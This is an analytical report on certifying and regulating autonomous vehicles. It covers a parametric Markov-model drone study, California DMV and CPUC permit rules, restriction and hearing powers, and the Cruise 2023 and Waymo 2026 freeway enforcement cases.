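Bakirtzis and colleagues demonstrate early-phase testing with a drone and a ground robot that deliver parcels in the same neighbourhood. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands where it is and stays there until the connection returns. An incident occurs if the drone is on the ground in the same place as the robot.

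They model this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. The process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Here, each state consists of the positions of the drone and the robot and whether the drone is connected. The positions are points on a grid that represents road intersections.

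The drone chooses its next move, while the robot moves at random. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state, and software can search for the policy most likely to succeed. The requirement, ¬Crash U Goal, is that no crash occurs until the drone reaches its goal (U means "until").

In a *parametric* Markov decision process, the designers write some probabilities as letters because they don't yet know the values. Here, *p*₁ is the chance that the drone loses its connection at a given step, and *p*₂ is the chance that a grounded drone regains it. The program Storm then calculates the best policy and its chance of success for many values of *p*₁ and *p*₂.

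At first, the designers might assume that the two probabilities are equal and depend on signal strength. Under this assumption, the drone delivers its parcel without crashing at least about 93% of the time.

### Why separating two probabilities matters

It may seem odd that a very unreliable connection doesn't push the result far below 93%. A simplified version with invented numbers helps explain this. Suppose the drone has a fixed route of seven steps and may lose its connection once at each step. While it is on the ground, the robot reaches its position with probability *r* = 0.01 in each time step. If the robot does not come, the drone reconnects with probability *p*₂ and continues to the next step of its route. The chance *c* that the robot arrives before the drone leaves is then:

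*c* = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₂)*c*, so *c* = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*₂)

The chance of completing the whole route without a crash is (1 − *p*₁*c*)⁷.

| Chance of losing the connection (*p*₁) | Chance of regaining it (*p*₂) | Deliveries without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 94% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 93% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 84% |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 58% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 54% |

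If the two probabilities are equal, a drone that often loses its connection also regains it quickly, so it never stays on the ground for long. The risk at each step cannot exceed *r*, and the success rate over a seven-step route, chosen to match the published figure, cannot fall below 0.99⁷, or 93%. These limits do not hold for a drone that loses its connection often and regains it slowly.

If later tests of the real drone show that the probabilities differ, the designers would return to the early phase and calculate the chance of success for each combination of *p*₁ and *p*₂. In the published results, some combinations make a safe delivery likely, while others leave the drone more likely to land in place and cause an incident.

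A certifying body can turn such results into a condition, such as the 2022 paper's example that *p*₁ must not exceed 0.15. The current design might meet this limit in a suburb but need changes for a city, where concrete and steel weaken the signal. The operator could fit a more reliable radio or have more signal towers built. In the simplified version, though, the success rate with *p*₁ at 0.15 drops from 94% to 58% if the drone takes much longer to reconnect, so a real permit would probably need limits on both *p*₁ and reconnection time.

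Limits like these are useful because testers can check them fairly quickly. If a drone lost its connection on 15% of steps, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 19 steps in a row without losing it. Measuring the crash rate directly would take far more flying. But the 19 steps would have to be a fair sample of the area, since the connection may be good beside a signal tower and poor at the far end of the street.

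If the city's buildings provide safe landing zones, the drone can wait on a roof and cross to the next one only when it can do so without a collision. Bakirtzis and colleagues report that such a policy succeeds for all values of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The certifying body could then drop the limit on lost connections and require suitable roofs instead. The drone might have to wait a very long time for the robot to leave the delivery point, so the designers may need to add battery charge to the model, which could change the permitted contexts again. The policy also depends on knowing where the robot is, which the model assumes.

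The 93% figure assumes that the drone follows the best possible policy and that the robot moves at random, but a real delivery robot may be heading for the same door as the drone. Even if the figure were correct, up to 70 of every 1,000 flights could fail, which a regulator would be unlikely to accept.

### Can a small grid support a real permission?

Real streets are much more complicated than a grid. On a grid of 10 by 10 points, the drone and the robot can each be in 100 places, and the drone is either connected or not, which makes 20,000 states. Each additional robot multiplies this number by 100, so with three robots there are 200 million states. Adding 20 battery levels raises the total to 4 billion, and the model still contains no people or cars.

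Bakirtzis and colleagues reply that "scalability is not an issue" because the model has to provide only part of the proof, testing provides the rest, and modellers can concentrate on behaviour that leads to harm. They also suggest that regulators and designers could simplify the surroundings or give the machine less autonomy.

This reply is only partly convincing. A small model is good for exposing bad designs, since a drone that can't avoid one robot on a grid is unlikely to be safe in a city. But a drone that passes may still hit a child or a parked van, because the model includes neither. The designers have to decide what to leave out before they know what matters, and then rely on testing to find their mistakes. This moves much of the difficulty from computation to testing, where rare events can take millions of miles to appear.

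The paper notes in a footnote that partial models can run into bottlenecks, and it lists scalable methods as something researchers still need to develop. Its demonstration covers only the early phase and includes no flights by a real drone. The demonstration supports using small models to choose tests and set provisional limits, but it does not show that the whole process would work for a city.

### A first permit in California

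California's rules also take vehicles through stages, but the stages depend on whether a person is in the driver's seat and how far the vehicles have driven. A company first tests with a driver, then without one, and then applies for deployment. The rules now allow heavy autonomous vehicles on the state's roads for the first time, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Mishra (2026) reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000. A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 test miles before it enters commercial service, and a driverless truck needs at least a million. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, reports that 200,000 of the truck miles must be driven in California.

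The company must drive the test miles on public roads throughout the domain where it wants to operate. An application for a driverless car must include a description of the safety case and the past year's records of crashes, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The California DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. It must approve a complete application if it is satisfied from the testing that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

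The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explained the rules when the department first proposed them, gives only "prior experience" as the basis for the 50,000-mile minimum. The department added that it would not rely on the minimum alone and would judge each application as a whole, so the mileage is a condition for applying and does not guarantee approval.

### Seven changes that need an amended permit

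Once a company has a deployment permit, the California DMV requires an amended application for any of these changes:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| A different level of automation | A car that needed a person ready to take over can now manage without one |
| A new type of road | Freeways join the city streets |
| More than 15 mph above the approved top speed | The limit rises from 45 to 65 mph |
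| A new geographic area | The service extends to the next city |
| Removal of a restricted condition | The permit no longer excludes fog |
| A new make or model of vehicle | The company installs its driving system in a van |
| Different days or hours of operation | A daytime service also runs at night |

The company can't deploy the change until the DMV approves it. The company must pay a fee of $3,275 and submit an updated safety case, which it can support with road tests or simulation. It must also complete at least 25,000 further test miles for an ordinary car, 10,000 for a low-speed vehicle or 250,000 for a heavy truck. It must give local authorities written notice of the roads, hours and starting date, but it doesn't need their consent.

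An increase from 50 to 65 mph stays within the 15 mph threshold for speed changes, but it makes the braking distance 69% longer. The company can't repeat the increase, because the rule measures it from the speed on the approved permit.

The California DMV says it requires fewer miles for amendments because the company has already been through the first application, and the amendment builds on it. This makes sense if a robotaxi service is expanding into a similar neighboring suburb. It is less persuasive for a first move onto freeways, where a car may meet problems that never arise at 30 mph. The minimum is the same in both cases, and even a clean record over 25,000 miles is weak evidence, as the zero-event bound showed.

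The rule also sets no minimum mileage for the new conditions, although a company that adds freeways must include them because it has to test "throughout the intended operational design domain". The company can complete all 25,000 miles with a test driver on board. This is a sensible precaution on unfamiliar roads, but the driver may step in before anyone learns how the car would have handled a problem alone.

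For heavy trucks, up to 200,000 of the 250,000 miles required for an amendment may come from other states, if the company supplies the same reports as for testing in California and the driving conditions were the same or comparable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable conditions as similar in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and road markings. These criteria could also help a certifying body decide which contexts are "nearby" in dynamic certification. A good record on desert highways in one state would be reasonable evidence for permitting a truck on similar highways in another, but weaker evidence for permitting it on a foggy coastal road.

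California's system has no clear equivalent of transitional testing, in which the testers look for failures. A mile on an empty road at noon counts as much towards the minimum as a mile through roadworks in heavy rain. DMV officials can compensate, because they may request any further information they need to assess safety, such as how the car performed at 200 lane closures.

### A second regulator for paying passengers

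In California, the DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may drive on public roads, but a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for driverless rides. In the terms of dynamic certification, the DMV mainly regulates contexts and the commission regulates one particular use.

The commission's main requirement is a passenger safety plan. The plan covers, for example, how passengers find the right car, how they reach staff during a ride, and what the company does if someone outside the car threatens them. If a change to the service would materially affect the plan, the company must submit a revised plan for approval.

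The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved such a revision on 14 August 2026. The DMV had already allowed Waymo to deploy in more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The approval let Waymo charge for driverless rides in the new areas and in the Ojai from that day. The document also gives the dates of two earlier expansions.

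| Expansion | DMV approval | Commission approval | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 days |
| More of the Peninsula, and San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 days |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 days |

Waymo was responsible for 68 of the 266 days because it did not file its revised plan until 28 January 2026. In May, the commission's staff asked for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later, and the approval came three months after that.

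The staff examined only whether the revised plan met the commission's requirements. They received 29 responses in favour of the expansion and two protests, from San Diego's public transit agency and its taxicab committee. The agency feared that stalled Waymo cars would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted local governments to have a say in where the cars operate. Both bodies warned of damage to the taxi trade.

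The California Public Utilities Commission staff set the protests aside. They wrote that local control and competition with taxis were policy questions for the commission's separate rulemaking, and that the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV.

This division of work is reasonable, since two agencies could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same braking system, but it caused a timing problem. The DMV approved the expansion in November, before the outage in December. When the transit agency raised the danger of blocked tracks in early 2026, only the commission's approval was still pending, and the commission left road safety to the DMV. The commission did consider part of the problem, since Waymo's answer in May described how it protects riders and the public during disruptions. But keeping the cars away from the trolley tracks would have required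 the DMV to restrict a permission it had just widened.

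## The legal power to restrict, suspend or revoke in California

The California DMV gained a formal power to restrict a permit only when it adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. Its earlier deployment rules let it suspend or revoke a permit but had no provision for withdrawing only part of it. The earlier edition of its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also had sections on suspension, revocation and reinstatement but none on restriction.

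The DMV seldom used these powers. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists only two companies it had acted against. One was Pony.ai, whose test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV soon took away the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare rounding error that had shut down the driving software, and they accepted the company's fix for the three affected vehicles. The DMV gave the permit back by late 2022 but required a safety driver. Under the current rules, it could have left the permit in force and required a safety driver from the start. The other was Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023, when the DMV had no power to order a partial cut.

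### What the DMV can order

Under the California DMV's deployment rules, a restriction can take any of these forms, alone or in combination:

- fewer vehicles, either everywhere or in one part of the permitted domain
- a smaller domain, for example without certain areas, road types or weather
- shorter hours
- a test driver or support person in the vehicle

The list is not exhaustive, and the California DMV's announcement of the rules also mentions speed limits. In its final statement of reasons, the DMV describes restrictions as "proportionate responses to specific issues", for cases that don't call for a full suspension or revocation.

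Each form of restriction suits a different problem. Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents but leaves the risk per mile unchanged, so it helps most when stuck cars are clogging a district. Barring cars from a type of road works well when the fault occurs only on that type of road. A test driver can catch mistakes anywhere, including ones nobody has identified yet, but the company must then pay one for every car.

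Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, supported the new powers but asked the DMV to require a human driver only in vehicles that a human can drive. The DMV's reply doesn't address this request, but the rule accepts "support personnel" as an alternative to a driver, so an attendant who can't steer might satisfy it.

Each order applies to a particular permit. A robotaxi company may hold one permit for its commercial service and others for testing, so an order against only the commercial permit could still let it run the same cars as driverless test vehicles. In November 2026, the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

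### Grounds for action

The rules separate the grounds that require the usual 30 days' notice from those that allow immediate action.

| Type of problem | Grounds for action after 30 days' notice | Grounds for immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Danger on the road | Unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death | Imminent hazard |
| Information | Incorrect or misleading data; failure to answer a DMV inquiry properly; failure to report certain changes within 10 business days | Misrepresented safety information; autonomous functions missing from the permit application |
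| Compliance | Any breach of the state's autonomous vehicle law or the deployment rules; insufficient insurance or other financial cover | Suspension or loss of the company's state licence as a vehicle manufacturer |
| Federal findings about the driving system | – | An open recall; a finding that the system disables a required safety feature |
| Trucks and transit | A federal out-of-service order; a suspended motor carrier permit; a federal transit directive | The same three grounds |

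The two lists overlap, which gives the DMV some choice over how fast to act. If a company leaves the worst part of a crash out of its report, officials could treat that as misleading data and give 30 days' notice, or as misrepresented safety information and act the same day.

A recall is the federal procedure for correcting a safety defect. In an autonomous vehicle, the correction may require only a software update. The company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files the report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The DMV may then immediately suspend operation of the recalled vehicles, but it can't use the recall to stop any others. The suspension could cover the whole fleet if every car runs the defective software. The power is less useful if the company has already updated its cars by the time it reports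 the defect.

The DMV doesn't have to use any of these powers. It could leave a permit unchanged during an open recall if, for example, the defect affected only a warning light.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as Inside Global Tech points out. The California DMV says it chose the phrase to match the standard NHTSA uses when it investigates defects. When Zoox asked for a clearer definition, the DMV listed incidents that can prompt an inquiry. This answer is circular because the list includes operation that poses an unreasonable risk.

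A loose standard lets officials act on dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. But a company can't tell in advance how many red lights its cars can run before the DMV issues an order, and it would struggle to show that the DMV had treated a competitor more leniently.

The definition of "imminent hazard" requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury during the investigation. The DMV cited an imminent hazard when it barred Waymo from freeways, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Teamsters California, a labour organisation, wanted the definition to include minor injuries and likely crashes. The DMV declined, replying that it could still restrict or suspend permits for lesser risks.

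The definition doesn't specify how high a likelihood must be to count as "substantial", and whether a fault meets that standard can depend on the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly committee's paper, an average of about 1.9 million a month. If a fleet of that size had a fault that caused one severe injury per 2 million miles on average, and the investigation took a month, the chance of at least one severe injury in that time would be 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%. If the fleet drove only 150,000 miles a month, the chance would be 7%. Officials might reasonably find an imminent hazard in the first case but not in the second, although each car is equally dangerous.

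The earlier rules let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it judged from the vehicles' performance that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The DMV says the new wording is clearer and matches federal thresholds. It also appears to set a higher standard, because a car can be unsafe without being likely to injure anyone severely in the next few weeks. The new rules give the DMV milder measures, but it may need stronger evidence to act immediately.

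When a risk is unreasonable but not imminent, the company can keep operating during the 30-day notice period. In that time, a fleet of Waymo's average size in those years would drive another 1.9 million miles. If its cars entered closed lanes 5 times per million miles, the unacceptable rate in the running test, officials could expect about nine more entries before the order took effect.

In the deployment rules, the provision on immediate restrictions applies when a company's "autonomous vehicle testing" poses an imminent hazard, and the 30-day ground of unreasonable risk also refers to testing. But the same rules define deployment as operation outside a testing programme, so a company that runs a commercial service could argue that neither provision covers it.

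This probably makes little difference for immediate orders, because another provision allows an immediate restriction when "deployment" poses an imminent hazard. The problem is greater for orders with 30 days' notice, because no similar provision refers to unreasonable risk in deployment. The DMV could usually rely on a breach of the rules instead, since companies must certify that their vehicles are designed to obey traffic law. A hearing officer might also read "testing" broadly, but replacing the word would be safer.

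### From a police notice to a restriction

A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority also complained that driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly and blocked lanes for minutes to hours. California's legislature responded to the city's safety concerns with AB 1777, a 2024 law that created the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. Police officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026.

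A notice could lead to a restriction in the following way:

1. An officer stops a robotaxi that has run a red light. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene. The officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.
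3. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 24 hours of receiving it.
4. The DMV sends a preliminary information notice, its first formal inquiry, and asks about all similar incidents.
5. The company reports 20 more red lights since its last software update, all at one type of temporary signal. The DMV gives 30 days' notice that it will bar the cars from streets with such signals, or orders this immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

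The notice carries no penalty of its own. The California Assembly Transportation Committee says it is unclear what action, if any, the DMV may take in response, and points out that a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. The DMV dropped an enforcement provision from the section about notices because its general powers over permits already covered the matter. The DMV may therefore use notices as evidence, but even ten of them have no automatic consequence. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety asked for public disclosure of violations. The DMV agreed that the cars must obey traffic law, but did not commit in its reply to publishing the notices.

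Some notices may never reach the DMV. The company's deadline for reporting a notice starts when it receives the notice. The industry asked for this because a notice sent by post could take days to arrive. But if nobody finds a notice left in the car, the company has no duty to report it. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car must send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, the officer may send the DMV a copy but doesn't have to, and according to the committee's paper, it is unclear how police could check that the company had forwarded the original. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy in every case would solve this.

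The DMV can also start an inquiry without a police notice, for example after a credible report from a city, a member of the public or social media. Zoox had wanted the rules to exclude unverified public reports. The DMV first proposed that companies answer a preliminary information notice within 72 hours and a fuller request for information within 10 days. Zoox asked for 7 and 21 business days. The final rules require a good-faith effort to answer within a "reasonable time", which the DMV can shorten if it suspects an imminent hazard. The DMV can act against the permit of a company that answers late, but lateness is harder to prove without a fixed deadline.

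### Why there is no three-crash rule

Two members of the public proposed a "strike system", in which a company with more than three accidents would face a public hearing and possible suspension. Teamsters California suggested penalty points like those for human drivers. The California DMV adopted neither proposal. It called the three-accident threshold rigid and said that strikes are designed for enforcement against individual drivers, whereas under its own rules it evaluates the safety of the whole system.

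The DMV was right to reject a simple crash count, which would mostly measure how much a fleet drives. Suppose a large fleet drives 1.9 million miles a month and has one crash per million miles, while a small fleet drives 150,000 miles a month and has five crashes per million miles. The large fleet would typically reach its fourth crash after about two months and the small fleet after about five, even though the small fleet crashes five times as often per mile.

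That objection doesn't apply to a threshold based on a rate, such as the score in the running test. Companies must describe safety performance indicators in their safety cases, so some thresholds may already exist. The enforcement rules don't mention them, and crossing one doesn't automatically trigger a review of the company's permit. The DMV could require a review at that point without committing itself to a restriction. This would give companies more warning and make it harder for officials to overlook a gradual increase in risk.

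Teamsters California and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, also asked for a mandatory halt to operations after injury crashes. The DMV replied that it could already suspend or restrict a permit after a serious incident and could request an analysis of the cause. This case-by-case approach avoids stopping a fleet when another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi, but the public must rely on officials to act quickly when the robotaxi is at fault.

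### Contesting an order

A company can request a hearing on any restriction, suspension or revocation, but whether it can keep operating in the meantime depends on the type of order. For example, if it receives a 30-day notice on 1 June and requests a hearing by 11 June, the DMV must hold the hearing before the order takes effect on 1 July. The request alone does not delay the order, but if the DMV has not held the hearing and reached a decision by 1 July, it must postpone the order until it has, which benefits the company.

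If the company receives an immediate order on 1 June, it must comply that day. It has until 6 June to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, so the hearing could be as late as 27 June. The order stays in force throughout, so a slow hearing costs the company money. It is sensible for the company to bear this risk of delay if the DMV reserves immediate orders for serious dangers.

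The director of the DMV conducts the hearing or appoints a department officer or employee to do so. That person may understand the technology and the case file better than an outsider would, but this means the department reviews its own order.

The hearing rules also suit restrictions less well than suspensions and revocations. After an immediate suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue, and the DMV may end it or keep it in place. After an immediate revocation, the DMV may uphold the revocation or replace it with a suspension. The rules contain no equivalent instructions for a restriction. They also limit the issues at a hearing to the listed grounds for action, although the main dispute over a restriction is likely to be how far it should go. Read literally, the rules would let a company argue that its cars pose no imminent hazard on freeways, but not that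 a lower speed limit would have been enough.

### Lifting a restriction

The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied with the company's evidence. The DMV made this duty explicit after companies complained that they had no clear way to resume operating after fixing a problem. The rules still set no deadline for the DMV to respond, so a company may wait some time after submitting good evidence.

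The earlier rules required the DMV to verify that a company had "taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The new text requires it to verify that the company has *described* how it addressed the deficiencies, and then to be satisfied that the company did address them. A careful official would probably ask for the same evidence under either version, but the new wording could lead a less careful one to accept a well-written report as sufficient.

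The new rules also set no minimum test mileage for lifting a restriction, although they do for widening a permit. This is reasonable if the restriction followed from a loose sensor bracket that mechanics have replaced on every car. It is harder to justify if the software misread roadworks, because a fix that works at the sites in the incident reports may fail at other roadworks.

The operator also produces the data, and its choice of test sites and simulations may favour the operator even if every figure is correct. Teamsters California asked for independent audits of safety cases, but the DMV did not require them and pointed to its power to request information and investigate. Officials can use that power to deal with false or missing data, but it doesn't give them a test of their own.

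The DMV could reduce the problem by choosing the test sites itself. Suppose officials pick 60 lane closures that the company has not seen, and the cars handle all of them correctly with test drivers on board. The DMV could then be 95% confident that the cars would fail at fewer than about 1 in 20 similar closures (3/60). This result would not rule out a failure rate far too high for a driverless service, but a single failure in the test would be a strong reason to keep the restriction. The cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

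The DMV can combine and vary restrictions, so it could also lift one in steps. For example, it might first replace a freeway ban with a requirement for a test driver on freeways, then allow a few driverless cars there by day, and remove the remaining limits only after those cars had driven past enough roadworks.

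## Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

On 30 September 2021, the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo, which let them charge the public for autonomous services. General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2023 the DMV barred Cruise's driverless cars from all public roads in California, and in 2026 it barred Waymo's from freeways only.

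### A smaller fleet, then a collision

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car with a passenger on board entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering an emergency call. The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

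On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, for which the programmed response was to pull out of traffic. The car then moved off again and travelled about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

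The safe choice here was to stay still, although pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition. The fallback worked only if the software classified the crash correctly. The software misclassified this one, so a manoeuvre designed to reduce risk added to the woman's injuries. Any car in the fleet could have done the same after a similar impact. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision.

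### What Cruise showed the DMV

Cruise staff met DMV officials the day after the crash and played a video of it. According to the DMV, the video ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video at the first meeting.

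Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then, but staff did not mention it aloud, and by the firm's account the officials left the meeting unaware of it. The firm found no proof that staff intended to deceive anyone and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

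On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car. Two days later, Cruise also stopped driverless service in its other cities.

The DMV set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement. Cruise never got the permits back, and the California State Assembly's transportation committee lists it as having lost both. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023. During 2024 the company paid $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to settle with the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report in a federal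 investigation. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, which made the suspension permanent in practice.

Cruise had a software fix within about five weeks of the crash, but it needed much longer to regain the regulators' trust. The loss of trust helps explain why such a broad suspension was defensible. To restrict only part of a permit, officials have to know which operations are dangerous, and most of that information comes from the company. In October 2023, the DMV had just concluded that it could not rely on what Cruise told it.

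### Waymo's first closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). By the following April, its cars were driving into closed freeways. The fullest account of the spring and summer is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Federal rules require the manufacturer to fill in this form when it reports a defect, so the sequence of events is Waymo's own account.

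One Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures. Waymo doesn't give an end date for this restriction or say which cities it covered, but its cars were on Bay Area freeways by 18 May.

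That day, seven of them drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that the pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, a spokesperson said the company expected to resume these routes "soon".

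Waymo's Safety Board discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more data, and a week later decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 automated driving systems capable of driverless freeway operation. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, because it was in the software.

In its filing of 17 June, Waymo told NHTSA that it would update the form once it had deployed a remedy. It did so on 2 July, with these dates:

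| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| 29 June | Every vehicle capable of driverless operation has the update |
| Late July | Public freeway rides return, according to press reports |

Waymo doesn't explain why public rides resumed a month after its own return to freeways. It may have used that month for trips without paying passengers, which would have been a sensible intermediate stage.

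### Who restricted the cars in May?

In a June statement quoted by The American Bazaar (2026), Waymo said that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and had notified state and federal regulators. In November, however, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that the new incidents had occurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions", as quoted by Popa. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) has the plural, "prior restrictions". He does not say in either version who imposed them.

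The federal documents support Waymo's account. According to the recall report, the company's own committee restricted freeway driving. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also attributes the change to Waymo, which "modified the scope of vehicle operations". But the letter is not independent confirmation, because NHTSA was acknowledging what Waymo had reported.

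Neither document mentions a DMV order in May, and Groveman's statement doesn't claim there was one. Most likely, Waymo restricted itself and informed the DMV, which later called this a prior restriction. Officials may also have asked for the pause or agreed on its terms, as they had with Cruise's fleet cut, in which case both descriptions would be fair.

Who could end the restriction depends on who imposed it. If Waymo imposed it, the company could lift it on 25 June without showing the DMV anything, but if the DMV had ordered it, Waymo would first have had to satisfy the department that it had fixed the problem. The DMV had gained the power to issue such an order on 28 April, less than three weeks before the seven cars drove between the cones.

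### The evidence for the summer return

The remedy included new software that recognized freeway construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. When a car detected that it might be in such a zone, the software also made it slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for a car that had entered one.

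Waymo lists these changes in the recall report but gives no test results, such as how many closures the updated cars had passed or how often the old and new versions failed at the same sites. Federal law did not require Waymo to include them, since NHTSA does not have to approve a software remedy before the manufacturer installs it. Waymo may have had good internal evidence, and it may have shared some with the DMV.

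The first freeway trips came only nine days after the first software updates. Waymo had presumably tested the software before then, but even a road trial with no failures would have been weak evidence that the updates worked. Suppose the updated cars still failed at 1 freeway closure in 2,660, and the fleet met 20 closures a day. They would fail on average once every 133 days, which is also the time between 25 June and 5 November. A nine-day trial would cover 180 closures and have a 93% chance of finding no failure.

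Another Waymo recall gave regulators reason to be careful. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. Installing a fix in every car completes the recall but does not show that the cars now behave correctly.

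### Burlingame and the traffic break

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

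The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, citing an imminent hazard. Groveman based that finding on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment are present, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On the same day, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, which ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, when the *San Francisco Business Times* broke the story.

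Waymo filed two more recalls later that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still in development, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that 11 entries into closed lanes led to that recall, so the three cars near Burlingame were apparently not the only ones. The other recall concerned robotaxis that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. At the end of November, Waymo's driverless cars were still off the freeways, and the DMV had announced no date for their return.

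### Why the fault came back

Waymo has not published a detailed cause for the Burlingame entries, so any explanation is partly inference from earlier incidents. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs at ramps leading into planned closures. A better list of closures could prevent much of that, and Waymo seems to have taken measures of this kind in April. In the Bay Area in May, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between cones from the next lane. A list helps less there unless it gives the exact lane and when the crew puts out the cones.

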